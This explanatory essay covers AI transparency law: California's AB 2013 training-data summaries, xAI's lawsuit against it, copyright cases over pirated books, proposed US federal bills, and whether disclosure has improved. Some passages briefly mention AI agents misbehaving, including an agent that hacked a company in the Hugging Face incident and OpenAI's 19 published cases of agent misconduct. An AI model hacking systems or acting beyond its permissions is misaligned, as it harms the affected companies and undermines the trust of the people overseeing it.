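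Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered people who report violations of the AI Act. They can also cover people who go to the press, but usually only if official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger.

### The fight over training data in California

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data before they release a system or a substantial update to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law has no minimum company size, so it covers small developers as well as OpenAI.

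Lawmakers weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges instead of exact sizes. Lobbyists had argued that more detail would hinder competition.

The published summaries are correspondingly vague. OpenAI wrote that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, which would also describe most of its competitors. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three, including some about how it acquires and processes data.

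Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also claims that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes its property by destroying its trade secrets, and is too vague.

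In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. But its own summary, like OpenAI's, names only broad groups of data, from which a rival would learn almost nothing. The company's better argument is that California could later demand more, because the law doesn't define how much detail a "high-level" summary needs. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

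Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains how the appeal could affect more than training data disclosure. The judges must decide how strictly to test a law that compels companies to disclose facts. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state needs a compelling reason and a closely tailored law, and few disclosure laws might survive. The lower court applied an intermediate test. California argues for a more lenient one because the disclosures are factual statements about a product. A broad victory for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis to sue over future laws and delay them.

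A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that supports California in the case, thinks xAI will probably lose.

### What copyright cases have revealed

Lawsuits can uncover much more specific facts than these summaries do, because a company that is sued has to hand over relevant internal records. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company for copying their books. Judge William Alsup described some of what the records showed in a June 2025 ruling.

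One of Anthropic's founders downloaded nearly 200,000 pirated books in early 2021. The company then downloaded at least 5 million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and at least 2 million from another site. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Judge Alsup ruled that training on books could be fair use, as could scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before a jury could decide the damages. The settlement compensated authors but also ended the fact-finding.

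In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI identified two collections only as Books1 and Books2. Court records from a case against the company linked both to LibGen and showed that OpenAI had deleted them in 2022. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. In a case against Meta, documents unsealed in January 2025 showed that staff had worried about using LibGen and that the decision had gone up to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

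These records support the view that copyright was an important reason for secrecy about data. OpenAI gave away little of competitive value by naming LibGen, since a rival could have downloaded it too, but admitting to using pirated books could cost a company more than a billion dollars.

Courts don't always get a full answer. Meta told the plaintiffs in another case that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. In a music publishers' case against Anthropic, another judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of model output in dispute, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports.

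Litigation is also slow. Anthropic downloaded the LibGen books in 2021, and Alsup described the download four years later. Plaintiffs can demand only information relevant to their claims. An author has no reason to ask how a grader scored a coding agent, but a company that an agent had hacked might. The company could also ask for the agent's prompt, which OpenAI left out of its Hugging Face report.

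### Three ways a disclosure law can fail

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training data tend to rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that the required information is enough to achieve the law's aim. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel, for example, has to be able to check the training data for it. A summary of the data can't tell her, and no law the researchers examined lets her check. Questioning the model isn't reliable either, because it may have learned from a book without being able to repeat any of it.

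In one case against OpenAI, the court allowed data owners to inspect training data. Shen and colleagues warn that even with such access, an inspector who searches only for exact passages would miss paraphrases and translations.

The second assumption is that somebody will enforce the law. Enforcement has been weak for American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random checks and won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

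AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. California's consumer law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state could try to count many violations. Still, a developer that had pirated half a million books would risk far more by admitting it than by publishing a vague summary. Because the penalty is weak, developers have a reason to leave out the facts that would matter most in court.

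The third assumption is that accurate information will change what companies do. Customers may not understand the information, and if every good model was trained on copyrighted text, they have no alternative. Companies can also disclose too much. After American labels had to declare sesame, more products listed it, since makers faced little risk from over-reporting. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material is similarly safe for the company, whatever the data contains.

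*AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (MLex, 2026) describes a brief defending AB 2013 from two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers. They argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its data, which can include personal information or test questions that the model has already seen. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but OpenAI's summary would not tell an expert which test questions were in the data, so the argument supports a more demanding law than AB 2013.

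Another reply is that experts can use information that ordinary customers ignore. Shen and colleagues agree, and recommend writing laws with journalists, academics and non-profits in mind. The EU's standard form makes these groups' work much easier because every company answers the same questions, so AI Accountability Lab can score Google's form against other companies'. California lets each company design its own summary.

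Once a developer makes a public statement, plaintiffs can also compare it with internal records, and rivals may have the expertise to spot a false claim. Shen and colleagues mention that the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over the labelling of a pomegranate drink. Rivals of AI developers could help enforce disclosure in the same way, but only if the statement is specific enough to be false, which OpenAI's summary hardly is.

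The EU has partly fixed enforcement, since the AI Office can compare the public summary with the confidential documentation and the Commission can impose large fines. It is harder to fix a law that requires too little to achieve its purpose. Stricter enforcement of AB 2013 would mostly produce more summaries like OpenAI's unless California also required more detail.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to disclose how they train frontier models. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to the Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws.

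*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
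| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approach | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would give officials the most new information. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so they would see systems that the public might never hear about. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, and to do that it would have to keep measuring them.

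The draft would make developers liable for harm that their models cause to outsiders through unintended actions. A company hacked by an AI agent could sue under that rule and demand records of how the developer trained the agent. Copyright plaintiffs rarely need such records. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer.

Developers are also trying to shape the law. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thought it was much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop. Anthropic's public concern about racing would be more persuasive if it supported rules that restricted it as well as its rivals.

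Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors could learn a great deal, but the public will benefit only if the auditors can publish some of it.

### Does a common rule make candour cheaper?

A company that discloses more than its competitors can lose customers or give away an advantage. A law that binds every company should reduce this problem, but it works better for some kinds of information than for others.

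Suppose a leading developer is 12 months ahead. Its training methods would save a rival six months, while the rival's methods would save the leader one. If only the leader publishes, its lead shrinks to six months. If both must publish, it shrinks to seven months. The leader therefore has almost as much reason to oppose a rule that binds both as to refuse to publish on its own. Sending the methods to a regulator in confidence avoids most of this loss, so the EU's approach to technical documentation makes sense.

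A developer that discloses incidents and training mistakes mainly risks looking worse than companies that stay silent, and a common disclosure rule could largely remove that risk. If every developer had to report whether its graders had accidentally seen a model's reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI would no longer stand out for admitting that theirs had. A common rule is most promising for this kind of finding, but no law in force clearly requires developers to publish it.

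Requiring developers to report incidents is also not enough unless they must look for them. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that never searches its agents' runs may comply without reporting anything. Regulators could correct this by requiring developers to disclose their searches too.

California's annual summary is anonymous, which spares honest companies embarrassment and may make them more willing to report. But the anonymity also prevents customers from using the summary to choose careful developers over careless ones.

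None of these laws binds every competitor. A developer can train a strong model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and stay outside SB 53, as Moonshot appears to have done with Kimi K2. Foreign companies that don't offer their models in Europe or the United States can ignore both sets of rules and still read everything that others publish.

### Has disclosure improved since the duties began?

Companies now publish some documents that did not exist before. OpenAI's EU form for Astra contains facts about data that its system card leaves out, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted summaries for California. The law is very likely the reason, since each document was written to meet a specific requirement.

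Google published the model card for Gemini 4 Argon on time, after publishing the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. SB 53, which requires a report at or before release, may be part of the reason, and so may public criticism of the earlier delay.

There is little sign that the laws have made companies more open about training methods. Astra's system card still leaves out the model's size, computing and architecture. OpenAI published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, but did so under a voluntary framework, and the Hugging Face incident became public because the victim reported it.

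Nobody has yet measured the change across the industry. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than others in 2025, mostly for information about how people use their models, but those companies may have been more open before they signed. The study came out before California's duties began. A new edition of the index could compare the same companies before and after, but it would not cover what they tell regulators in confidence. To judge that, the public needs regulators to publish how often they asked for documents, how often companies refused, and what kinds of problem the regulators found.
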